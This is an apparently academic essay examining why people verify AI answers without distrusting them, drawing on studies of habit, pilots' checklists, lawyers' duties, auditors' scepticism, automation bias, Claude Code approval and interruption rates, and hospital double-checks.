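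Someone who looks up every figure a chatbot gives her before pasting it into a spreadsheet may doubt the figures. She may instead have decided once to always look them up, a policy that is perhaps sensible because deciding each time also takes effort. Or checking may be a habit, and seeing a figure and an open spreadsheet may start her searching before she has thought about it.

Only the last of these is a habit in Wood and Neal's sense. They distinguish habits from plans, citing an experiment in which people who had planned to study at a set time and place did so only if they still cared about studying.

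An experimenter could make three changes and see whether she keeps checking:

| Change | If she checks out of habit | If she checks from doubt | If she follows a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new layout removes the cue but makes checking no harder | She checks less | No change | No change |
| A far more reliable model runs behind the same screen | No change at first | She checks less once she notices | No change until she reconsiders |
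| Somebody else has already verified the figures | No change at first | She stops | She stops |

Telling her that somebody else has already verified the figures is the nearest equivalent to feeding the rats until they are full. Her opinion of the chatbot stays the same, but she no longer gains anything by checking. If she believes the figures have been verified and still opens a search for the first dozen, habit is the best explanation.

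Switching a person to a more reliable model is a weaker test of habit, because a habit and a policy should both carry over, and a very cautious person might keep checking too. The experimenter would also have to ask how much the person trusts the new model, to confirm that their trust had risen.

Adding the four statements to a survey like Pyae's could be an easier way to test the idea. Gardner and colleagues report that as a habit gets stronger, people's intentions predict less of what they do. If something similar is true of trust, trust should predict checking among people who say they think before they check, but only poorly among people who say they check automatically. Pyae's near-zero correlation could then be an average over the two groups. Comparing the groups reliably would take many more than 153 people.

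Even a strong habit may cover only the start of a check. Someone can open a search without thinking, but they have to pay attention to work out whether a web page supports a figure the chatbot gave.

The existing evidence mostly counts against a rigid habit. Yazan and colleagues found that people with more trust checked less, which would not happen if everyone checked out of habit regardless of trust. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant that was helpful at first and then became deceptive. After the change, the share of responses from people who asked the assistant and then checked the video rose from 7.9 to 15.7 per cent for short videos and from 9.9 to 13.8 per cent for long ones. People seem to have been reacting to answers that looked wrong, but they had hardly had time to form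 a habit with this assistant.

People's written accounts also make their checking sound deliberate. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study described considering how much a wrong answer would matter, how well they could judge the answer from their own knowledge, and how illogical it seemed. When Pyae asked what would make people confident without double-checking, the 77 who answered most often asked for sources. People who can name something that would let them stop checking are probably checking for a purpose. But a survey question makes people think up reasons, and they are unlikely to mention checks they make without thinking.

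*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) offers a hint of routine. It surveyed people at an academic institute three times in about six months. By the third survey, 39.1 per cent had settled on the same sequence of thinking, searching the internet, asking ChatGPT and then working on the result. A fixed sequence lends itself to habit because each step can cue the next. However, these people searched before they had the chatbot's answer, so the search was not a check on it. The percentages for that survey fit a group of 23, in which case 39.1 per cent would be nine people.

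People can check an AI's answer partly from habit and partly from doubt. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) found that situations trigger habitual responses regardless of a person's goals, but that people can act on habits and goals together. So some of the 82 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who opened web pages for every question may have started each search out of habit and searched harder when an answer looked doubtful.

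### Checks that pilots make on every flight

Airline pilots check that the wheels are down before every landing, even if they have never known the landing gear to fail. The airline's procedures require the check whether or not the crew trusts the equipment.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes how pilots do these checks. One pilot flies and the other monitors. At set points in the flight, a pilot goes over the switches and displays in a standard order, called a flow, and sets whatever needs setting. The crew then uses a checklist to check the most critical items again.

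For each item on a typical checklist, the monitoring pilot reads out a challenge, such as "landing gear". The flying pilot looks at the item and gives a standard reply, in this case "down, three green", which refers to the three lights that show the wheels have locked. The monitoring pilot then looks too.

Pilots also cross-check what they enter into the aircraft's systems. When air traffic control clears a flight to a new altitude, one pilot sets it and says it aloud, and the other verifies it on the display. Berman observed a first officer enter a change to the climb settings in the flight computer, then pause before activating it so the captain could look at it first.

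Berman, an airline pilot himself, watched 60 ordinary flights from the spare seat in the cockpit, at three airlines. He recorded every departure from the written procedures that he could see, however minor. There were 899, or about 15 per flight, and 585 of them were in the use of checklists or in monitoring. They included:

| What the crew did | Times in 60 flights |
|---|---|
| Made a required callout late or not at all | 211 |
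| Left out a required verification | 113 |
| Skipped the flow and went straight to the checklist | 48 |
| Replied to a checklist item without looking first, or said it was set when it was not | 43 |
| Ran the checklist from memory | 17 |

Dismukes and Berman stress that crews nearly always followed procedure. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 items, and a pilot could deviate from the procedure for each item in several ways, so they estimate that crews deviated on probably well under 1 per cent of opportunities.

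But pilots left out some checks far more often than others. A pilot must call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time. A chime also marks this point, and pilots are supposed to call before it sounds so that the call serves as an independent warning. They have only a few seconds to do so and are often busy, but Dismukes and Berman also suspect that the chime's reliability makes them complacent. So pilots' opinion of the equipment may affect even a compulsory check.

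Of the behaviours described here, replying without looking is the closest to a habit. Dismukes and Berman suggest that a pilot may reply automatically, without realising that they have not looked at the item. In Wood and Neal's terms, the challenge has become the cue and the spoken reply the response. The pilots can complete the exchange without either of them looking. One captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances at a panel of eight controls, hears the challenge "Pressurization?", looks at one of the eight and replies "Set".

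In 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation control in the manual position. The crew missed this during their flight preparations and again on the checklists before starting the engines and after take-off. They passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

Pilots rarely find out that they have stopped looking properly, because the item is nearly always set correctly anyway. Dismukes and Berman traced the outcome of each departure from procedure on 31 of the flights, and 89 per cent had no visible effect. Pilots caught and corrected only one of the 113 missing verifications. Dismukes and Berman think that pilots' habits of verification can slowly wear away under these conditions without their noticing.

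Habit can also make a check more dependable. Many pilots switch on the taxi light when they receive clearance to land, as a reminder that they have it. This helps only if they look at the switch before touching down. One pilot had formed a strong habit of looking at it at 500 feet on every approach. Reaching that altitude prompted the pilot to look at the switch, whereas a checklist challenge may prompt only a spoken response.

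These explanations are interpretations, as Dismukes and Berman acknowledge. Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction their heads were turned, and could not reliably tell a slip from a deliberate shortcut. Crews that deviated from checklist procedures more often before take-off also tended to do so more often afterwards, with a correlation of .54, perhaps because some pilots are stricter or because some flights are harder throughout.

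### Habits and professional duties

A pilot who checks the landing gear is following a rule, and may have no personal habit of checking things. The airline writes the rule into a manual, trains pilots to follow it and sends examiners to watch them. The rule applies to new recruits from their first day, before they can form a habit, and the airline can change it overnight.

A pilot who has followed a rule a thousand times may well have a habit too. Researchers could test this by seeing what happens when the airline drops the item from its checklist. A pilot who was only obeying the rule would stop checking it, while one with a habit would keep checking for a while, as long as the cue was still there.

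Lawyers have a professional duty to check AI work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises that a lawyer who relies on a generative AI tool's output without appropriate independent verification could breach the duty of competence. Before submitting AI-assisted work to a court, lawyers must review it, including its citations, and correct any errors. The association's opinions are advisory, and the states discipline lawyers.

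The opinion requires lawyers to check AI outputs, but how much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Less may be enough when a lawyer's experience with the tool gives them good reason to rely on it. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of the contracts and found them accurate need not reread every contract.

A lawyer who trusts a research tool and still looks up every citation in a court filing may be doing what the profession requires. In a survey like Pyae's, this lawyer would appear as someone who checks without distrust. Some of Pyae's respondents who always verify work-related output may likewise have employers who insist on it, and researchers could easily ask them whether they do.

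### What happens as people gain experience

If checking were a habit, people should keep checking as they gain experience with a system. One company's records show that programmers gave up one kind of oversight and did more of another.

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, runs commands and changes files by itself. Until August 2026 it normally asked the user to approve each action, though users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40 per cent.

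Users can also interrupt Claude while it works. Those with around 10 sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

#### Did checking change form?

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each of Claude's actions in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people can trust an agent more and still monitor it.

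Interruptions are an uncertain sign of checking, though. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for them, the most common, at 32 per cent, was that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The rise in interruptions may also follow from the switch to automatic approval. Someone who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing, so they seldom need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21 per cent when approval is automatic, however experienced they are. If both kinds of session have equally many turns, the overall rates are:

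- with 20 per cent automatic approval: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- with 40 per cent automatic approval: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

This would produce Anthropic's figures even if nobody became more watchful. The gap between 1 and 21 per cent is large, so the switch may explain only part of the rise. Anthropic also says experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them.

Interruptions also fell among Anthropic's own staff, who came to rely on Claude more. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this pattern if people step in when they need to.

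Users may also check Claude's work after it has finished, by testing the program or reading the code. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate would show this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers know little about whether the people who read an agent's code most carefully are equally careful when they approve its actions.

#### Did approval become a reflex?

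Users who still approve Claude's actions by hand may not be checking them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. General trust in Claude can't explain this difference, because the requests and the plans come from the same system. Habit could explain it, if users have learned to click "yes" whenever a permission prompt appears. But most commands are harmless, so approving 97 per cent of them could also be about right, and users may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

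An experiment gives better evidence that people weren't reading the prompts. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

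This decline looks more like habituation than habit. Habituation means paying less attention to something the more often it appears. It can happen within an hour, whereas the habits Lally and colleagues followed formed over weeks. Trust may also have contributed to the decline, because somebody who has seen 50 harmless commands has reason to expect another. The testers who had seen the most prompts may also have been the fastest to click.

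About 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start of the session, too early for repetition within the session to explain it. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the result when it announced that an automated check would replace most of these approval prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

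In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners said that how closely they examined an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of an action. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

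#### Did different people stay on?

Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, and the experienced ones may have been unusual from the start. Its approval figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions between those dates, a user had to average nearly five a day.

Suppose one in five new users is an enthusiast who turns on automatic approval in 40 per cent of sessions from the first day, and the rest turn it on in 15 per cent. The average among new users is then 20 per cent. If only the enthusiasts keep using the system, the average among experienced users is 40 per cent, even though no one's behaviour has changed.

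Following the same people over time avoids this problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for public projects. The study split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and the approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier halves to 36.8 per cent in the later ones. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28 per cent less so.

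Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise, of 14.5 percentage points, from reviewers' first reviews to their latest. For that comparison they pooled everyone's reviews and sorted each one by how many its reviewer had already done, so the busiest reviewers may dominate the later figures. The rise of 6.7 points is the safer estimate of how much individuals changed.

The reviewers also commented less on specific lines of code, averaging 0.79 comments per review, down from 1.01. The drop was largest among those who had become more approving. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of reflex, arguing that people who had only adjusted their trust would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before.

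I don't think that follows. The rule for when to check implies that someone with good reason to expect fewer mistakes can sensibly look less closely. Reviewers also write comments largely to say what needs fixing, so they would write fewer if the code had improved. It may have improved, since the companies behind the agents updated them during the study, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

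A later change to Claude Code could help to separate these explanations. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most paid plans have started with an automated check that blocks risky actions, so many new users no longer begin by approving each action themselves. If these users interrupt Claude about as often as experienced users do, the earlier rise in interruptions probably came from the switch to automatic approval. If they still interrupt less at first, Anthropic could follow them for a few months to see whether they start to interrupt more or whether those who seldom interrupt stop using Claude Code.

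## Is checking a disposition of its own?

Besides habit, temperament may lead some people to check a chatbot they don't distrust, just as some people read every contract before they sign it. Suppose Ana and Ben use a chatbot for the same work and both expect it to be right 95 per cent of the time, but Ana looks up half of its answers and Ben looks up one in twenty. They trust the chatbot equally, so trust can't explain the difference.

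To count as a disposition, the difference between Ana and Ben would also have to last and carry over to other systems and tasks. Ana would still check more than Ben next year, with another company's chatbot, and on recipes as well as spreadsheets. If she checked more only in one program, a habit tied to its layout would be a better explanation, and if she did so only this week, a mistake on Monday might have made her careful.

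Each existing study tests part of this, but none seems to have followed people for long enough, or across enough systems, to test all of it with AI answers.

### How much people differed in one session

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. If the other 54 did so for half of the questions on average, people opened pages about 55 per cent of the time overall. If everyone had a 55 per cent chance of opening pages on every question, about five people would have done so for all six and about two for none. So people clearly differed in how inclined they were to check that day.

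The researchers' statistical model allows a rough estimate of how much they differed. The model gives each person a tendency to open ordinary pages, measured in log-odds, and treats what is left over as chance. In a logistic model like this one, the chance part has a fixed variance of π² ÷ 3, or about 3.29. The published table gives a variance of 28.5 between people and zero between questions. The share of the remaining variation that lies between people is therefore:

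28.5 ÷ (28.5 + 0 + 3.29) ≈ 0.90

"Remaining" here means after accounting for trust, how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, and the model's other predictors. Among people with average trust, someone one standard deviation above the middle would open a page for more than 99 per cent of the questions, and someone one standard deviation below it for less than 1 per cent.

By the earlier calculation from the same model, trust accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people, or somewhat less if checking lowered the trust ratings. The other four-fifths are differences among people who reported the same level of trust. Measurement error in the trust ratings explains little of that remainder, because the four trust statements had a reliability of .93 and correcting for the error raises trust's share only from 21 to 22 per cent.

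Trust accounts for even less of the differences in whether people consulted other AI sources (about 6 per cent, by the same calculation) or sent the chatbot another message (about 4 per cent). Yet people differed nearly as consistently in these behaviours as in opening ordinary pages.

In another experiment, people could use an AI system's advice, its explanations and the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that those who scored higher on a scale of trusting beliefs and intentions used the evidence less, with a correlation of −.29. Trust explained about 8 per cent of the variation in the use of evidence. The other 92 per cent includes measurement error and anything else that varied between people, such as how much they already knew, as well as any disposition to check.

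### A lasting trait or a plan for the day?

The figure of 90 per cent probably overstates how much people differ, because so many of them checked either everything or nothing. Someone who opened pages for all six questions might have a 90 per cent chance of doing so each time, or a 99.99 per cent chance. Six questions are too few to tell which, but the two chances are far apart in log-odds, at 2.2 and 9.2. The model assumes that people's tendencies follow a bell curve, and the curve has to be very wide to put so many people at both ends.

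A cruder calculation uses the raw counts instead of a bell curve. If the 54 people in the middle each opened pages for exactly three questions, 73 per cent of the variation in checking was between people. If everyone had the same tendency to check, chance alone would produce about 17 per cent.

Some of the 63 people who were recorded as never opening a page may still have checked. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have avoided the tracking by doing the survey in a separate browser window. Anyone who did would count as a non-checker for every question. About 56 people opened no other source, ordinary or AI, but roughly 30 of them checked by sending the chatbot at least one message.

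The zero variance between questions doesn't show that people ignore what they are asking about. The questions differed in how often people got them right, but all six were about obscure facts and each correct answer earned the same ten pence, so participants had little reason to treat any one as more important. If the experiment had mixed questions about drug doses with requests for café names, differences between questions would probably have accounted for much more of the variation.

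The biggest difficulty is that everyone answered the questions in one sitting. One participant might have decided at the start to look everything up because the researchers were paying for correct answers, while another might have wanted to finish quickly. Both would behave consistently for 20 minutes, and their plans for that day would appear in the model as stable traits.

Surveys about everyday use suggest that such plans mattered. Of the 1,000 AI users Warren and colleagues surveyed, 39 said they never verify a chatbot's responses and 14 said they always do, so about 95 per cent verify them some of the time. In the experiment, only 27 per cent of participants checked some answers but not all. The samples and questions were different, but most of the people who checked everything or nothing in the experiment probably check some of the time in everyday use.

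People could still have a disposition to check. Ana and Ben both check some of the time, but they differ in how often. To find out whether such differences last, researchers could log the same people's use of two chatbots in several separate weeks, with a mixture of important and trivial questions, and ask about trust at the start of each week. If, among people with equal trust, the rate of checking with one chatbot in January predicted the rate with the other in June, that would be strong evidence of a disposition.

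### Do people who call themselves checkers check more?

A questionnaire is a cheaper way to look for a lasting difference between people. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed a 13-statement questionnaire through six studies with 1,341 people. Five statements are about verification, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". The others are about wanting to understand how AI works and thinking about its effects on society.

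People's answers about verification were fairly stable. Among 92 people in Singapore who answered twice, a week apart, the two scores correlated at .75. In a separate group of 122 people, who answered two weeks apart, the correlation was .66. At that level, about 73 of every 100 people who scored in the top half the first time would do so again. But two weeks is a short time over which to test a trait, and some people may have remembered their earlier answers. A habit or a rule at work would also keep the scores stable.

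Scores on the whole questionnaire correlated only weakly with positive attitudes toward AI, which Lau and colleagues measured with two statements, one of which was "I trust artificial intelligence". The correlation was −.13 in one sample and a non-significant .14 in another. We would expect weak correlations if checking were separate from trust, but the questionnaire also measures curiosity about how AI works. Enthusiasts may score high on curiosity and low on verification, so that the two cancel out. A correlation between trust and the five verification statements alone would be a much better test, but Lau and colleagues don't report one.

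Questionnaire scores also poorly predicted what people said they had just done. In the last study, 191 people judged whether 12 statements from a chatbot were correct. Half were false. Some statements came with a link to a relevant page, and others had a broken link, an irrelevant one or none. Afterwards, people reported how many statements they had verified. Their questionnaire scores explained 2 per cent of the variation in that number and 3 per cent of the variation in how many methods they had used.

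Explaining 2 per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about .15, the same as Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance. That is strikingly low for two self-reports about checking AI given in the same session. Lau and colleagues had told participants that they didn't need search engines or other AI tools, which may have discouraged some who would normally have used them.

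People differed greatly in how much they checked within a single session of Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but a questionnaire about general tendencies hardly predicted checking in a single session of this one. This may be because what people do in one sitting depends mostly on the circumstances of that sitting, in which case the disposition is weaker than the 90 per cent figure suggests. It may also be that people don't know how much they check. Giving people the questionnaire a few weeks before logging what they look up would help decide between these explanations.

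### Thinking styles and complacency

A disposition to check, if there is one, may come from a broader trait. Two candidates are need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinion. In Lau and colleagues' first sample that measured these traits, the whole questionnaire correlated at .36 with need for cognition and .20 with actively open-minded thinking. Conscientiousness had almost no link with the verification statements in either of the two samples that measured it, though one might expect it to matter most.

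These correlations compare people's descriptions of themselves with other descriptions of themselves. Someone who likes to think of themselves as thoughtful may agree with statements about both enjoying hard problems and checking AI. Lau and colleagues looked for one form of this, a general tendency to give answers that make a good impression, and found no link with their questionnaire. But people can sincerely believe they are careful and still skip most checks.

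*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) looked at whether people chose to use AI for a task. People who enjoyed thinking used it about as often as anyone else, while people with more favourable attitudes to AI used it more. Together with Lau and colleagues' results, this suggests that attitudes to AI may affect whether people use it, while thinking style may affect how they treat the answers. This is tentative because the two studies involved different people and neither recorded whether they checked the answers.

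Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found that humbler people were better at rejecting pseudoscience written by AI, without becoming sceptical of everything. This fits the idea that people can be careful without being distrustful. However, the study was about what people believed, and a person can reject a claim that an herb cures cancer without looking anything up.

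Researchers on automation have mostly studied the opposite tendency, complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's 1993 questionnaire was a poor measure of it, because people who scored high on complacency caught more failures than people who scored low when the automation's reliability was constant. Merritt and colleagues argued that ideas about complacency had changed in the 25 years since, and developed a new scale to replace the questionnaire. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in computer security, describes the new scale as ten items on people's attitudes to using and monitoring automation when they have a lot to do.

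The new scale's focus on heavy workloads makes sense for pilots and plant operators, but it limits what the scale can show about chatbot users. Someone may leave a machine to itself when three other tasks need attention, yet still look up a chatbot's answer when they have time. The scale could help predict who leaves an AI agent unwatched during a long task, but it has less to do with whether a person opens a source before forwarding a single answer.

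### Neutral scepticism and presumptive doubt

Auditors are a closer parallel, because their job is to check whether a company's accounts are right, even though they often have no reason to suspect the people who prepared them. Professional standards require auditors to be sceptical. Quadackers (2009) explains in *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments* that the standards don't let auditors accept weak evidence just because they believe the managers are honest.

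Researchers disagree about what auditors' scepticism consists of. On the neutral view, auditors make no assumption about whether managers are honest and look for evidence either way. On the other view, called presumptive doubt, they assume some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise, as fraud investigators do. The neutral auditor is much like a chatbot user who checks without distrust, while the presumptive doubter checks because they expect to find something wrong.

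Each view has its own questionnaire. Kathy Hurtt's professional scepticism scale, published in 2010, measures the neutral kind as a personal trait. Its 30 statements cover having a questioning mind, suspending judgement, searching for knowledge, understanding other people's motives, self-confidence and making up one's own mind. Agreeing with the statement "I often accept other peoples' explanations without further thought" lowers the score. Researchers measure presumptive doubt by reversing the scores on the psychologist Julian Rotter's scale of trust in other people, which includes statements such as "most salesmen are honest in describing their products".

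Quadackers found no significant correlation between the two scales, so auditors who trusted people less were not noticeably keener on evidence. Only 96 auditors completed both scales, so a correlation of up to about .2 could easily have gone undetected. But if wanting evidence were the same thing as distrust, the correlation should have been strong.

### What the two kinds of scepticism predict

Quadackers gave 376 auditors in the Netherlands a case in which a client's profit margin had risen unexpectedly, and its finance chief said the company had changed its mix of products. Half of the auditors read that the client had cautious managers who followed strict internal controls. The others read about aggressive managers who sometimes ignored the controls and earned bonuses for short-term profit. The auditors then estimated how likely fraud was, listed other possible explanations, and budgeted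 hours for the audit work, which had taken 100 hours the year before.

The published regression results show how much these estimates changed with each kind of scepticism. Each figure below is the change that goes with being one standard deviation more sceptical:

| | Client with strong controls | Client with weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of fraud: less trust in people | +2.7 points | +8.5 points |
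| Estimated chance of fraud: higher score on Hurtt's scale | +2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| Budgeted hours: less trust in people | +3.2 hours | +5.7 hours |
| Budgeted hours: higher score on Hurtt's scale | +4.0 hours | +11.4 hours |

Less trusting auditors suspected fraud more, especially at the risky client. Auditors who scored higher on Hurtt's scale did not suspect it significantly more, but they may have planned more hours of work. If that held up, it would fit checking without distrust well. But the figures for hours are very uncertain. The link between trust and hours was not significant, and the link between Hurtt's scale and hours was significant only by a lenient standard. The apparent increase at the risky client could be chance. The two groups also overlapped only partly, since 181 auditors took Hurtt's scale and 291 took Rotter's trust scale.

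Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared the two scales directly in 96 auditors from one large firm. Presumptive doubt predicted sceptical judgements and decisions better than neutral scepticism did, particularly when the client was riskier. These are probably the same auditors who completed both scales in the earlier study, so this is a cleaner comparison but not an independent confirmation.

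This result is weaker support than it first appears for the old assumption that people check because they distrust, since several of the judgements in the experiment were themselves expressions of suspicion. An auditor who thinks most salesmen lie will estimate a higher chance of fraud, whether or not they examine anything. Budgeted hours are the nearest thing to checking in the experiment, but they are only a plan, not a record of work done.

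Other studies that Quadackers reviews measure something a little closer to behaviour. Auditors with higher scores on Hurtt's scale noticed more contradictions in a set of working papers but caught fewer mechanical errors. Internal auditors with higher scores wanted to gather more evidence when there were signs of fraud. Training in fraud detection somewhat narrowed the gap between high and low scorers, so whatever the scale measures doesn't fully determine how people work.

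Seniority also seems to matter. Among 291 auditors in Quadackers' study, those in higher ranks trusted other people more, yet the partners made the most sceptical judgements. Quadackers suggests that they had learned to compensate for being trusting. Partners are also responsible for the final opinion, so a mistake may have worse consequences for them. Alternatively, the firms may have promoted people who were already careful. The study can't rule this out because it compared auditors of different ranks and did not follow anyone's career.

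Some researchers treat professional scepticism as a personality trait. *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) instead bases it on mindset and attitude, which can change with the situation. If scepticism is a trait, an audit partner who tests every figure in a client's accounts should also check a chatbot's travel advice, but if it is a mindset that comes with the job, the partner may follow that advice unchecked.

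## Does a check made without suspicion find the error?

People who check every answer out of habit, duty or temperament look at the evidence more often than people who check only when something seems wrong, but they can still miss the error when they look.

Researchers have rarely tested how well people check AI answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a car or diagnosing a patient. Nearly all the experimenters measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but few measured whether people doubted or tried to verify them. None seems to have compared checks made out of doubt with routine checks. The closest evidence comes from process control, aviation and hospitals.

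### Looking at the evidence and missing it

In the spacecraft simulation that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used, people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis tended to have opened the fewest readings. In later experiments with the same kind of simulation, some people opened all the readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run the simulation, 42 with a diagnostic aid and 14 without. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Each reading they opened, such as a tank level or a gas flow, appeared for ten seconds.

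The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 (61 per cent) had opened all the readings needed to detect the error. The readings weren't especially hard to interpret, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 42 followed the diagnosis after an incomplete check, so at most 35 made a complete one. At least 31 per cent of the complete checks (11 of 35) therefore missed the error.

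Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. On the earlier faults, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading. Manzey and colleagues call the failure a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people keep doing the check they learned but stop paying attention to what it shows. The extra time may result from catching the error, though, because someone who spots an odd value will stop to look at it.

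The students might also have noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls this strong automation bias, and calls the bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence. To find out which had happened, Manzey and colleagues ran another experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen.

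Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Only the fifth knew about the contradiction, and he could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

Three of the students who missed the error said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis had led them to expect. It was actually much too low. They may have misread the display, or they may have read it correctly and misremembered it after making up their minds. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions in simulated flights also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so a memory test cannot fully separate these explanations.

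Half of the 88 students had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. In the longer sessions, the early mistake sharply lowered students' trust, which slowly recovered while the aid was right but stayed below that of students who had not seen a mistake. The students who had seen the mistake continued to open nearly all the necessary readings, 97 per cent on average compared with 92 per cent for the others.

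It is less clear that those checks still worked well once trust had recovered:

| | Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Accepted it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen an early mistake | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Had not seen one | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Students who had seen the early mistake recently got nearly all the benefit from it. With 22 people per group, this could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if people kept opening the readings and gradually took in less.

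### Do two people catch more errors than one?

If one person may look at an error without noticing it, an obvious remedy is to add a second person. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this with students who flew a simple simulation, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. In each session it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

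In *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, Skitka reports that crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If one person misses 31 per cent of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10 per cent.

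However, the two members of each pair were not watching independently. Both saw the same message from the aid, so it could mislead them both. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. Another possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share a task. In a related NASA simulation, pairs of professional pilots made these errors too, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

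In half of the student sessions, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction, which made no detectable difference. Telling crews that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help either. Crews followed fewer wrong instructions when the experimenters also explained how people come to over-rely on such aids and what the resulting errors look like. These crews followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.31 for crews told only that they must verify and 3.84 for crews told that they could. They missed as many unannounced events as the others, perhaps because no instruction prompted them to check.

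Another experiment in Skitka's report is more directly about suspicion. After using a similar aid, 39 students estimated how often it had given wrong instructions. Those with higher estimates had followed fewer wrong instructions, with a correlation of −.44. (The report's summary reverses this result, as though students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors.) The correlation doesn't show that suspicion helped, because anyone who catches more wrong instructions will also remember more of them.

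### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of building in a backup. In a 2021 study, Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney, then compared what they saw with the patients' charts to find errors.

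Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the dose should be without hearing the first nurse's answer. Nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1 per cent. For 92.5 per cent, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared details such as the drug's name, so the second knew what to expect. The remaining 6.5 per cent had an incomplete double-check or none.

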